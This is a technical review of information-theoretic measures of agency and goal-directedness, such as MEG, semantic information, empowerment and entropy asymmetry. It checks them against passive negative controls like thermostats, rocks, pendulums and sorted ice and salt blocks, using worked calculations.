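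Their remedy is to penalize agents more heavily, for instance by doubling the length of each goal before converting it into a weight. How well this works depends on which speed prior is used for the devices. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that Schmidhuber's original version in effect counts a program's length twice and then adds the logarithm of its running time. The paper also introduces a variant that counts the length once.

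To illustrate the definitions with invented numbers, suppose a rule takes 50 bits to write, its running time of 1,000 steps adds about 10 bits, and a goal that copies the rule takes 55 bits.

| Speed prior for devices | Charge for the rule | Charge for the goal | Charge for the goal after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's original | 110 bits | 55 bits | 110 bits |
| Variant from Filan and colleagues | 60 bits | 55 bits | 110 bits |

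Without the remedy, the copied goal wins under both versions, as Orseau and colleagues feared. With it, the two tie under the original version, and the rule wins by 50 bits under the variant. A lead that large can also cause real goals to be missed. If a system pursues a goal that takes 40 bits to describe, and a fast rule of 50 bits predicts it equally well, the doubled penalty of 80 bits means the system is classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues offer the doubling only as an example and don't derive the factor of two.

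Armstrong and Mindermann found that penalising both families for running time does not rule out contrived goals. If the planner has access to the program that computes the reward, it can detect that the program is only a wrapper around a rule, and run the rule directly. The copied goal is then almost as fast as the rule, as well as almost as short.

### Why the thermostat stays on the border

Orseau and colleagues discuss three examples informally, but they did not run their formula on a thermostat. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, because the wish doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the opposite extreme. It can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge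 list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short and predicts a lot.

The thermostat lies between the two, as it did for Dennett. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as long as "keep the temperature close to the setting". Both predict the same switching, so further observations can't favor one description over the other.

The formula gives an exact result in a small example, which is not from the paper. In the cold or warm room from the MEG calculation, there are four possible rules, since the heater can be on or off in each condition. The possible goals are a comfortable room, an uncomfortable one, the warmest possible room and the coolest possible one. Each goal calls for a different rule; the warmest room, for instance, requires heating all the time. If the four rules and the four goals all have equal weights and the same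 allowance for mistakes, the rules as a group and the goals as a group give every record the same probability. The probability that the thermostat is an agent therefore stays at 50 per cent, however long it is observed. The same is true of a heater stuck on or one switched by a coin toss.

The tie depends on how we model devices, however. Suppose we keep the four goals but model devices as in the gridworld, estimating the probability of each action separately in each condition. After 100 correct decisions, half of them in a cold room, the odds are 13 to 1 for "agent". The thermostat's probability of being an agent rises from 50 to 93 per cent because the device family now has two unknown probabilities, while the agent family has only one unknown error rate. A researcher could therefore make the thermostat pass or fail as a negative control just by choosing how to model devices.

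An experiment can distinguish the two explanations if the rule and the goal predict different behaviour, as they do once a cooler replaces the heater. In the version with four rules and four goals, if a thermostat that has made 100 correct decisions closes the switch in a cold room after the cooler is installed, that one decision makes the odds about 100 to 1 for "device". But this assumes an agent would know about the cooler. If the researcher may also attribute false beliefs, as McGregor and colleagues allow, the odds would stay even, because an agent that wants comfort and thinks the heater is still there would close the switch too.

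## Do rocks, hurricanes and pendulums score low?

A researcher can test whether a goal predicts how a thermostat operates its switch. But a rock takes no actions for a measure like MEG to predict. Two groups of researchers have proposed measures that need only a record of the physical state of an object and its surroundings.

### The scrambling test

A bird that hides seeds in autumn survives the winter because its memory matches the forest. If someone moved it to another forest, its brain would be the same but its memory would no longer match, and it would probably starve. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn this into a general test. The researcher imagines many systems, each in its own surroundings, shuffles them to remove any match between system and surroundings, and calculates how much less well they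 persist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the information that helps a system persist "semantic". They suggest that the more of this information a physical system has, the more it is an autonomous agent.

The test needs a definition of persistence that covers rocks as well as birds. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, which they call viability:

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at some chosen later time. V is 0 if the later state is certain and −3 if eight states are equally likely. The reasoning is that a system has far more states in which it fails than states in which it works, so a system that could be in almost any state is probably not working. If a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and works in 2¹⁰ of them, an entropy of 55 bits means its chance of working is at most about one half. Low entropy does not guarantee that a system works,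 because it can also settle reliably into a state in which it has failed.

The value of the information is V without the shuffling minus V with it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also calculate how much of the match the system needs. If an animal has 1 bit of information about which of two places has food and 1,000 bits about things that never affect its survival, it needs only the 1 bit.

They apply the idea to three examples:

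- **Rocks in fields, over a year.** Rocks change very slowly. Swapping them between fields would hardly affect how many crumble to dust, so the value of their information is very low.
- **Hurricanes over the Caribbean in summer, over an hour.** A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cold air. But if it lands over another patch of warm sea under cold air, it will be much the same an hour later, so the value is again low.
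- **Food-hiding birds in a forest, over a year.** Birds in the wrong place cannot find their stores and more of them die, so the value is high.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that rocks and hurricanes score low, but they do not compute the scores. Their claim about rocks is hard to dispute. Their claim about hurricanes is less secure, because they consider a hurricane over an hour but a bird over a year. A bird in the wrong forest would not starve within an hour either. Over a week, a hurricane's survival depends on whether it meets land. If strong storms tend to be further out to sea than weak ones, shuffling their locations would send some of the strong ones ashore, and the hurricane's score might no longer be low. A fair comparison would use a period long enough for each system to fail.

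### A computed agent, and one that never moves

The paper computes one example, a simulated agent in a row of five locations. The food is equally likely to be at any of the five, and the agent starts in the middle with a correct record of the food's location. The agent moves towards the recorded location and eats once it is within one step of the food. If it has not eaten after five time steps, it dies.

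The agent starts with 2.32 bits (log₂ 5) of information about the food. Only 1.37 bits affect its survival, because it can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle locations. The value of the information is 22.1 bits.

This last figure, 22.1, depends heavily on the modellers' choice to give death an entropy of 100 bits. By a rough count from the published rules, shuffling leaves about a quarter of the agents to starve, so an entropy of 200 bits would roughly double the score. The score therefore has no natural scale on which 22.1 is high, and it is only comparable between systems that assign death the same entropy.

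Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that moves away from the food. The value of its information is −13.7 bits, because the agent would do better without it. But the amount of information that affects its survival is 1.37 bits, the same as for the food-seeker. They leave open which quantity is better for identifying agents.

The paper includes no passive control, but the model makes one easy to add. Suppose the agent has the same record of the food's location but never moves. It starves whenever the food is at either end, with or without shuffling, so the record is useless to it and the value should be zero. This report calculates a value of 0.97 bits, because the paper measures viability by entropy. Shuffling the record means it can no longer be used to predict whether the agent will starve, which makes the agent's later state more uncertain even though just as many agents die.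 If viability were the probability of being alive, an alternative that Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention, the motionless agent would score exactly zero.

### Later applications

Later researchers have mostly applied the test to systems that resemble living things. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, simulated a forager that burns fuel, detects food within a certain radius and turns towards it. They measured viability as expected lifetime and scrambled the information by adding noise to the forager's sense of direction. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

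A little noise made almost no difference, but beyond a threshold the forager's lifetime fell sharply. The threshold depends only on how far the forager can reach compared with how far it can detect food. If it can reach half as far as it can detect, it needs log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits of information about the direction of each item, and more precision doesn't help.

The closest thing to a negative control in this study is a forager with a completely random sense of direction. It still moves, eats and burns fuel, so it is a good matched control for sensing, but it is not a passive object. The test could also miss an agent in a rich environment. If this blind forager moves fast enough there, it bumps into so much food that it is practically immortal, so a forager with excellent senses would gain little from them. Sowinski and colleagues note that hurricanes and cells both depend on a flow of energy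 but that only cells count as agents, and they leave the comparison to future work.

*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) treats the plants of an imaginary planet as the agent. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, white ones reflect it and cool the planet, and together they keep the planet near the best temperature for growth. The study leaves out the scrambling step because the calculation would be too large, and reports only how strongly the daisies correlate with their surroundings. Daisies the same colour as the bare ground would be a good matched control, since they would grow and die with the temperature but could not regulate it.

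Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, review these applications and another to networks of coupled oscillators, which also show thresholds. These oscillators are very simple devices, so a threshold may not require anything much like an agent. Their only comment on hurricanes is that some non-living systems may "in principle" maintain themselves without semantic information. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) adapts the framework to an engineered system, but does so to tune that system.

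### Ice in freezers and salt in dry rooms

The rock scores low because any field suits any rock. Passive objects that need different surroundings are a harder test. Suppose a warehouse keeps equal numbers of ice blocks and salt blocks, with the ice in frosty freezers and the salt in warm, dry rooms. The blocks don't act, but ice would melt in a warm room, and salt in a frosty freezer would slowly melt the frost and dissolve into brine.

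The paper's definitions give an exact score for this case, although the paper does not include it. A block's material indicates where it is, so each block shares 1 bit of information with its surroundings. All the blocks survive if they stay where they are, but if someone shuffles them at random, half end up in the wrong place and fail. The table uses an assumed entropy of 100 bits for a failed block, the same as for the dead agent.

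| System | Information stored | Part that affects viability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-seeking agent (published) | 2.32 bits | 1.37 bits | 22.1 bits |
| Agent that never moves (calculated here) | 2.32 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Ice and salt blocks (calculated here) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 51 bits |

The blocks score more than twice as high as the food-seeking agent, and every bit they store matters to their survival. Redefining viability as the probability of surviving does not fix the problem here, because shuffling still lowers it from 1 to one half.

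Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a measure that ignores a system's history, so they cannot exclude the blocks by arguing that the real agents are the warehouse staff, who sorted the blocks and know where each one belongs. Sorting can also happen without people. We find ice in polar regions and salt flats in deserts because they would have disappeared elsewhere.

Another response is to test one kind of object at a time. Ice blocks moved from one freezer to another would survive, so they would score zero. But the researcher would have to impose this restriction. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest finding agents automatically, by searching for the starting arrangements, timescales and boundaries that give the highest scores. If the possible objects include ice and salt, this search would favour the warehouse arrangement.

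### Information gathered over time

Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a second quantity, "observed" information, for systems that learn about their surroundings as they go. A bacterium that keeps checking which way the food lies is their example. They use transfer entropy, which measures how much the present state of the surroundings helps to predict the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state already reveals:

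T = I(surroundings now ; system next | system now)

The vertical bar means "given", so the formula counts only new information. To scramble that information, the researcher leaves every system where it is but averages out the influence of the surroundings, so that each system's next state depends only on its present state.

This solves the problem in the warehouse. An ice block is always in a freezer and a salt block is always in a dry room, so anyone who knows a block's material also knows where it is. The surroundings add no information, so the transfer entropy is zero and so is the blocks' score.

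But the solution works only if the sorting is perfect. Suppose a tenth of the blocks of each kind start in the wrong place, where a block fails within a month. Normally, that tenth fails in the first month and the rest survive. The failures carry new information, because a puddle shows that the room was warm. The transfer entropy is 0.47 bits in the first month and zero afterwards.

Scrambling breaks the link between place and failure. A tenth of the blocks still fail in the first month, but they are now a random tenth, and most of them are in the right place. A tenth of the survivors are therefore still in the wrong place, and another tenth of the survivors fail in the second month. After five months 41 per cent of the blocks have failed, compared with 10 per cent without scrambling. With 100 bits of entropy for each failed block, the value of the "observed" information is about 31 bits,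 although the blocks observe nothing and their only response to where they are is to melt or dissolve.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert intended this quantity to separate observation from the correlations that build up whenever physical systems interact, but the warehouse example suggests that it does not always do so. A formula would probably have to distinguish sensing from acting to tell the blocks from the bacterium. Theirs does not make that distinction, which they consider an advantage.

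Dropping viability makes the problem worse. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) proposes comparing all the possible futures of a system with and without scrambling, whether or not anything survives. The score is the difference between the two sets of futures, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, divided by the number of bits scrambled. Bartlett offers the method for both living and non-living systems but computes no example.

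An ordinary rock fails this version of the test. Suppose one field has only red rocks and another has the same number of grey ones, and someone mixes them. A year later the rocks are still mixed, so mixing them changed the future of both fields. The score is 0.31 per bit, the same as for the ice and salt blocks. The rock gets a positive score because it stays wherever someone puts it, although this same stability gave it a low score in the original test.

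### The double pendulum

In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) ran their measure on a passive system, a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. It can swing chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start soon leads to a very different motion.

Their measure uses three variables: the state of the system (S), the action it takes (A) and the state that follows (S′). Forward uncertainty, H(S′|S,A), is what remains unknown about the next state when the present state and action are known. Backward uncertainty, H(S,A|S′), is what remains unknown about the state and action when only the result is known. The asymmetry is the difference between them:

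ΔH = H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′)

Hafez and colleagues set three conditions for agency. The state must not completely determine the action, the action must affect what happens next, and the asymmetry must differ from zero.

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) describe the pendulum as a "non-agentic control" in *The Informational Cost of Agency*. They simulated two batches of 300 pendulums, with both equal and unequal weights. The average asymmetry was about a millionth of a bit or less in each batch, and no pendulum's asymmetry was more than 0.0007 from zero. For comparison, 21 trained programs that control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had an average asymmetry of −0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

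This looks like a clear success, but a short derivation, which is not in either paper, shows that the pendulum could hardly have failed. Each of the two uncertainties is the joint entropy of all three variables minus the entropy of whatever is known:

H(S′|S,A) = H(S,A,S′) − H(S,A)

H(S,A|S′) = H(S,A,S′) − H(S′)

The joint entropy cancels when we subtract one from the other:

ΔH = H(S′) − H(S,A)

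The entropy of the state and action together is the entropy of the state plus whatever uncertainty about the action remains once the state is known, so H(S,A) = H(S) + H(A|S). In a steady state, where the system's states are equally varied from one moment to the next, H(S′) equals H(S). That leaves

ΔH = −H(A|S)

The asymmetry therefore equals minus the unpredictability of the actions, and it doesn't measure what the actions achieve. In a steady state, the third condition for agency repeats the first.

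The pendulum has no action variable, so its asymmetry is H(S′) − H(S). S′ is the same recording as S, shifted by one time step. In a window of 300 steps, they share 299 entries, so their entropies can't differ by more than about 0.03 bits. The differences also tend to cancel over many windows. Any recording without an action variable would give almost the same result, including a series of share prices or the position of a hunting hawk. The near-zero score therefore results from the decision to leave out actions and isn't evidence about pendulums in particular.

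The derivation also gives a prediction for a random policy. Suppose a program moves through a maze with four exits at every junction, and its runs are back to back so that the steady-state formula applies.

| Policy | Unpredictability of actions | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 2 bits | −2 |
| Takes the best exit 80% of the time, otherwise a random one of the other three | 1.04 bits | −1.04 |
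| Always takes the best exit | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrary fixed policy | 0 | 0 |

The random policy has the largest possible asymmetry. It also meets the other two conditions, because its actions are unpredictable and affect where it goes. The program that always finds its way out of the maze meets neither the first condition nor the third. If a larger asymmetry means more agency, the measure ranks the random policy as the strongest agent in the table and does not count the maze-solving program as an agent.

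Hafez and colleagues do not report a test on a random policy, and their estimation method might hide part of the effect. An entropy estimated from 300 observations can't exceed log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. The runner has many joints and motors, so the true entropy of its states and actions could easily be higher, and the estimated asymmetry would then be too small. The method can also create asymmetry where there is none. They sort each measurement into one of three bins, so different states can fall into the same bin, and a runner with a completely fixed rule can then seem to act unpredictably. Running a random policy and a fixed one through the same calculation would show how large these errors are.

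The two papers also disagree about what −0.56 means. Hafez and colleagues first take it to mean that backward uncertainty is larger, which follows from their definition. *The Informational Cost of Agency* gives the opposite interpretation, that forward prediction is more uncertain.

They also report negative asymmetry in every conversation they recorded between language models. The state is the whole conversation so far, the action is one model's reply, and the next state is the other model's next message. The steady-state formula does not apply because the conversation keeps growing, but ΔH = H(S′) − H(S,A) still holds. A single message usually contains a narrower range of words than a long conversation, so the result tends to be negative whoever is talking, and two programs that printed random words would probably pass too.

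### A pendulum with a copied reading

Hafez and colleagues use a second quantity to separate agents from passive systems. Bi-predictability, P, is the information that the state and action share with the next state, divided by the sum of the three separate entropies:

P = I(S,A ; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

P can't exceed 0.5. The pendulum batches averaged 0.476 and 0.473, while the runners averaged 0.33. Hafez and colleagues attribute the drop to an "informational cost of agency", because actions that depend on observations use up part of the total.

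However, some of the drop comes from adding a third entropy to the bottom of the fraction. Suppose a researcher records the pendulum's state twice at each step and labels the second copy "action". The copy adds no information about the next state, so the top of the fraction stays the same. The bottom now has three equal entropies instead of two, so P falls by a third, to about 0.32. The pendulum hasn't changed, but its score is now within the range of the trained runners, so P alone cannot distinguish it from them. The conditions for agency would still exclude the pendulum, because the copied "action" is completely predictable from the state.

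### What does a score of zero mean?

The pendulum's asymmetry of zero raises a question about low scores in general. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask the same question about MEG, which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than guessing does. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they alter the example of the mouse and the cheese in three ways.

In one version there is no cheese in the grid. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its best behaviour is again the same as random behaviour. In the last, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

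Rajcic and Søgaard object that a definition based on optimal behaviour is too permissive here, because any behaviour counts as optimal when nothing the system does makes a difference. The formula itself does not have this problem. They acknowledge that the rule that gave zero for the cheese behind glass may also cover the stone. If it does, the stone scores zero and passes as a negative control.

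But they also point out in a footnote that zero is the highest score available in the grid without cheese. The result therefore shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, not that the mouse lacks the goal. Each score is easier to interpret beside the highest score that any behaviour could have earned. These figures follow from the definition of MEG and are not in the paper.

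| Case | Score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that picks a side at random, with cheese on one side | 0 | 0.69 |
| Mouse in a grid without cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Stone | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse that falls into the black hole either way | 0 | 0 |

The random mouse could have gone to the cheese every time but didn't, so its zero is evidence that it isn't pursuing the cheese, or at least that it can't tell where the cheese is. The zeros in the other rows are not evidence for or against a goal, because no behaviour could have produced a different number.

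The black hole's score also depends on how the researcher describes the goal. A mouse that always takes the shorter route scores 0.69 if the utility function rewards arriving sooner. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly argue that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model its choices and their results.

They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' approach might handle such cases better, because it compares a system with the best result its abilities allow. But for the stone, the best result and the random result are the same, so the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined score is arguably better than a zero, because nobody could mistake it for a finding.

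Rajcic and Søgaard write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence" when discussing a harder case, in which two mice each try to guess what the other will do and the calculation becomes too large to carry out. The remark also applies to the stone and the passive objects in the other tests. A rock gets a low value in the scrambling test because almost nothing in a field can destroy it within a year. A bird in a garden full of feeders would also get a low value, because it would find food without remembering where it had hidden any.

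A more informative control would be a passive object that could get a high score but doesn't. For MEG, a researcher could drop a marble onto a sharp ridge, with cheese on one side or the other at random, and count the side it rolls down as its move. The marble can reach the cheese on every drop, so its highest possible score is 0.69, the same as the mouse's. If it rolls towards the cheese only half the time over hundreds of drops, its score will be close to zero, which is evidence that it isn't seeking cheese.

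## Can the way a control is modelled decide its score?

The double pendulum had near-zero asymmetry because its model had no action variable, and the mouse that always turned left went from zero to the maximum on MEG when the target changed. This kind of dependence is easy to study with empowerment, because the researcher chooses little more than which variable is the system's action, which is the result, and how much time passes between them.

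### Empowerment ignores what the system does

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure as an all-purpose guide for organisms and artificial creatures, which would prefer situations where they had more influence. Researchers have since used it to study agency. Friston and Constant (2026), for example, use it in a simulated T-shaped maze to illustrate a minimal notion of agency.

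The definition borrows the idea of channel capacity from communications engineering, where it means the most information that a line can carry from sender to receiver. The action, A, takes the place of the message sent, and what the system later senses, S′, takes the place of the message received:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here I is mutual information, p(a) is the probability of each action, and the maximum covers every possible way of mixing the actions.

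The mouse on ice has two actions and slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. Once we know which way it stepped, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain about where it ends up. If it steps each way half the time, the uncertainty about its final position before we know the step is 1 bit, so the step and the final position share 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits of information. No other mixture of steps gives more, so the mouse's empowerment is 0.19 bits. On a dry floor it would be 1 bit.

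Suppose again that the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The figures below follow from the definitions.

| Mouse | Gets the cheese | Information its steps carry | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps right | 70% | 0 | 0.19 |
| Steps right nine times in ten | 66% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Steps at random | 50% | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The most successful mouse and the random mouse have the same empowerment because they have the same legs and stand on the same ice. The information their steps actually carry is no better a sign of skill, since it is zero for the most successful mouse and at its maximum for the random one.

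This is deliberate. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining the agent's body without its controller and studying this "empty shell". Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, likewise assume a controller that is free to choose any action, whatever strategy the agent normally follows.

A measure that takes the policy into account can tell some of these mice apart. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define goal revelation as how much an observer can learn from someone's path about which goal they were pursuing. They prove that it never exceeds the information the actions carry, which never exceeds empowerment. If a mouse is equally likely to want the left side or the right, and steps towards the side it wants,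 its path reveals 0.19 bits about its goal, while the path of a mouse that steps at random regardless of its goal reveals nothing about it.

However, a mouse that always steps away from the side it wants also reveals 0.19 bits. A thermostat reveals more than either mouse. If a householder sets the dial to 18 or 22 degrees with equal probability, the room's temperature reveals the setting completely, which is 1 bit. The thermostat's score would be a problem for anyone who used goal revelation as an agency measure, but not for Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who designed it to study how much power people keep when they share an environment with an AI assistant.

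### One action, and an outside clock

In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos runs two negative controls for empowerment. The first is a simulated system that moves from state to state but has only one action. Its empowerment is 0 bits over one, two and three steps.

The definition guarantees this result, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the action, and an action with no alternative has zero entropy. The same holds over any number of steps, since the system can follow only one sequence of actions. Like the uniform random policy for MEG, this control can expose a mistake in the code but not a fault in the measure.

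The second control is an object that an outside clock moves between two positions. It could be, for example, a car-park barrier that goes up when the clock shows 1 and down when it shows 0. An attendant stands beside it with a lever that connects to nothing. Tsiokos calculates the empowerment twice, once with the clock labelled as the system's action and once as part of the surroundings. The table gives the probability of each result, assuming the clock shows 0 and 1 equally often.

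| What counts as the action | Action | Barrier down | Barrier up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock | Shows 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The clock | Shows 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The lever | Left alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The lever | Pulled | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the clock as the action, knowing the action removes all the uncertainty about the barrier. Choosing each action half the time gives the highest result, 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With the lever as the action, knowing it removes none of the uncertainty, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for any mixture of actions.

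The barrier moves the same way in both calculations, and the formula works correctly in both. The results differ only because of a modelling choice the researcher made beforehand, which makes this control more informative than the first. Researchers are unlikely to give a one-action system a second action by accident, but a biologist who filmed a jellyfish drifting in and out of a bay could easily attribute the tide's timing to the animal.

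The "free to act" assumption makes the mistake worse. If the clock strictly alternates between 0 and 1, anyone who knows its last reading can predict the next, so the new reading carries no information. Its empowerment is still 1 bit, because the formula treats the clock as if it could show either 0 or 1 at each step.

Experiments can prevent part of this error. Salge and colleagues require the researcher to rule out any common cause of the action and the result, and any influence of the result on the action. Suppose the attendant watches the clock and pulls his lever whenever it shows 1. In a recording, the lever and the barrier always agree and share 1 bit of information. If a coin toss decides when he pulls, as in the random probing that Klyubin and colleagues describe, the shared information falls to its true value of zero.

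But the same experiment doesn't help if the researcher has labelled the clock as the attendant's action. Setting the clock by coin toss moves the barrier, so the result is still 1 bit. The experiment shows that the clock controls the barrier, but it doesn't show that the clock belongs to the attendant. *unsupervised agent discovery*, a forum post about finding agents in unlabelled data, similarly notes that anyone who calls something an agent has already assumed which variables belong to it. Tsiokos lists this among the paper's limitations, because the model takes the boundary between system and surroundings as given.

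One way to test whether the clock belongs to the attendant is to send him home and see whether it keeps running. It would, which is a good reason not to count it as part of him. The same test gives stranger results for household devices. A plug-in timer that switches a heater belongs to the surroundings of the thermostat on the wall, because it keeps running when the thermostat is removed. If the manufacturer builds the same timer into the thermostat's casing, removing the thermostat stops the timer. The thermostat's score could then rise from 0 to 1 bit, although the heater goes on and off at the same times as before.

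Labels also affect what an increase in the score means. Tsiokos gives a simulated system three levels of "skill", and its median empowerment over two steps rises from 0.73 to 1.00 and then 1.34 bits. In the model, greater skill means that the system's moves slip less often. But grit on the ice would help the mouse in the same way. If the mouse slid the wrong way only one time in ten, its empowerment would rise from 0.19 to 0.53 bits, and we couldn't tell from the score whether the mouse or the ice had changed.

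A zero can also result from a convention. When Tsiokos removes the system's ability to repair itself, no state remains from which the system can be guaranteed to stay safe. The program then records the system's empowerment as zero, even if it could still push left or right for a while.

### How much empowerment does a thermostat have?

None of these papers calculates the empowerment of a thermostat, but we can do so for a simple room. Suppose the room starts at 20 degrees, warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. Salge and colleagues show that when each action has only one possible result, as here, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results.

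| How the researcher models the thermostat | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Either heater setting is available; temperature after 1 minute | 1 bit |
| Either heater setting is available; temperature after 3 minutes | 2 bits |
| The same, but recording only whether the room is above or below 20 degrees | 1 bit |
| The thermostat's rule fixes the heater setting | 0 bits |

After three minutes the room could be at 17, 19, 21 or 23 degrees, depending on how long the heater was on, and four possible results give a score of 2 bits. A program making one move from a maze junction with four exits gets the same score. Over fifteen minutes the thermostat would score 4 bits. Recording the temperature more coarsely merges results and lowers the score. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives a similar example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so it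 can't perceive the effect of pushing.

The zero in the last row depends on what counts as an available action. A thermostat's controller is the strip of metal that bends with the temperature. If we remove the strip, as Klyubin and colleagues suggest, the remaining switch can be on or off. If we count the strip as part of the body, the thermostat has only one possible action at any moment, and it scores zero for the same reason as Tsiokos's one-action system.

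Either choice is defensible, but the researcher has to treat the positive control in the same way. A maze program also follows fixed code. If that code counts as part of its body, the program has only one possible action at each junction and also scores zero. Removing the controller from the maze program but not from the thermostat would produce a large gap between their scores, entirely because the two were modelled differently.

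### A simulated thermostat that senses no temperature

Kagan and colleagues simulate one device from each of their three classes: reactive (Class I), with a memory (Class II) and adaptive (Class III). The "thermostat" multiplies an input signal by one of two fixed numbers:

output = gain × input

A square wave, which alternates regularly between on and off, selects which number applies. The input doesn't affect the square wave, and the output doesn't affect the input. The model doesn't represent a room or its temperature.

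A real thermostat is a difficult case because it responds to the warmth its own heater produces. The simulation replaces this feedback with an outside clock. It therefore tests the measure on a clock-driven amplifier, and we learn little from it about whether the measure can handle a thermostat.

The other two devices are memristors. The ideal memristor has an internal state that sets its resistance. Current through the device raises this state, which fades over time. The adjusting memristor also changes the strength and offset of its own input, based on slow averages of its recent activity.

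Kagan and colleagues ran the same tests on all three. When they plotted output against a smoothly varying input, the "thermostat" traced two straight lines, one for each gain. The ideal memristor kept tracing the same loop, which they take as a sign of memory. The adjusting memristor traced a loop that drifted over time, a sign that its rule was changing. They also measured how long each output took to change sign after its input did. This delay was zero for the "thermostat", constant for the ideal memristor and growing for the adjusting memristor.

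A real thermostat that switches on below 19 degrees and off above 21 would not produce the first of these patterns. If we slowly warm the room from 18 to 22 degrees and cool it again, the plot is a rectangle that repeats with every cycle. By the researchers' own criterion, this loop is a sign of memory, and therefore of Class II.

Another of their tests needs a better control, because a device with a fixed rule can still respond differently to fast and slow signals. In this test, they fed each device a signal whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the gain in a moving 4-second window. The ideal memristor's gain settled to a constant, while the adjusting memristor's gain rose with the frequency.

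Kagan and colleagues' list of Class II systems includes the RC low-pass filter, a resistor and capacitor that let slow signals through and weaken fast ones. For a filter with its cut-off at 1 cycle per second, the estimated gain would fall from about 0.99 at the start of the test to about 0.01 at the end. I calculated these figures from the standard formula for such filters; they are not in the paper. The filter doesn't contradict Kagan and colleagues, who say only that a changing gain reveals "memory or adaptation", but it does mean that this test cannot separate Class II from Class III. Repeating a signal at a constant frequency would be a better test, because the filter's gain would stop changing.

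### One thermostat in three classes

The paper's lists of examples split thermostats between Class I and Class II, and its formal definitions add to the problem. In Class I, anyone who knows the device's rule can work out the input from the output, apart from random noise. The simulated device meets this condition, because dividing its output by the gain recovers its input. A real on/off thermostat doesn't, because the heater would be on whether the room was at 12 degrees or 17.

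The definition of Class III has two parts. A rule turns the present input into an output, and a second rule uses the present rule and its output to produce the next one:

output now = T(input now)

next T = G(T, output now)

An ordinary thermostat also fits Class III. Let T be "switch on if the temperature is below the threshold". The threshold is 19 degrees when the heater is off and 21 when it is on, because the heater stays on until the room reaches 21. The thermostat's last output therefore determines the rule it applies next, as Class III requires.

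The ideal memristor also fits the definition. Its rule is to divide the voltage by the present resistance, its output is the resulting current, and that current changes the resistance it applies next. Kagan and colleagues keep it in Class II by arguing that only its internal state changes, while the form and constants of its equations stay fixed. But the form and constants of the adjusting memristor's equations stay fixed too. If its adjustable strength, offset and slow averages were counted as part of its internal state, it would also belong in Class II.

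Both descriptions predict the same currents, so no recording could show which is right. They differ in whether the modeller calls a changing quantity a "state" or part of the "rule". The adjustments are slower than the changes in the internal state, which gives some reason to treat them separately, but speed is a matter of degree and isn't part of the definition. Recurrent neural networks raise the same question. The paper lists them in Class III, but after training a recurrent network usually has fixed connections and a changing internal state, much like the ideal memristor.

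### What would refute a necessary condition?

The adjusting memristor reaches Class III, the top class, though few people would call it an agent. Kagan and colleagues claim only that membership in Class III is necessary for agency, so this result is not a false positive.

The claim is that being in Class III is necessary for agency, but not sufficient. A memristor that is in Class III and lacks agency is therefore consistent with the claim, while an agent in Class I or II would refute it.

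The decisive test is therefore a positive control. One candidate is a chess program that remembers the moves of the current game but never learns, because its rule is fixed. Anyone who regards this program as an agent has a counterexample. Kenton and colleagues would probably object that it is an agent only together with the training or the programmers that produced it, so this case is unlikely to settle the question.

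A bigger obstacle is that states can be relabelled as rules. If someone presented a system that is undoubtedly an agent but has a fixed rule and a memory, a defender of the claim could describe the memory as part of a changing rule and move the system to Class III. No observation could then count against the claim. To make it testable, Kagan and colleagues would have to specify beforehand which quantities belong to the rule and apply that decision to every system they test.

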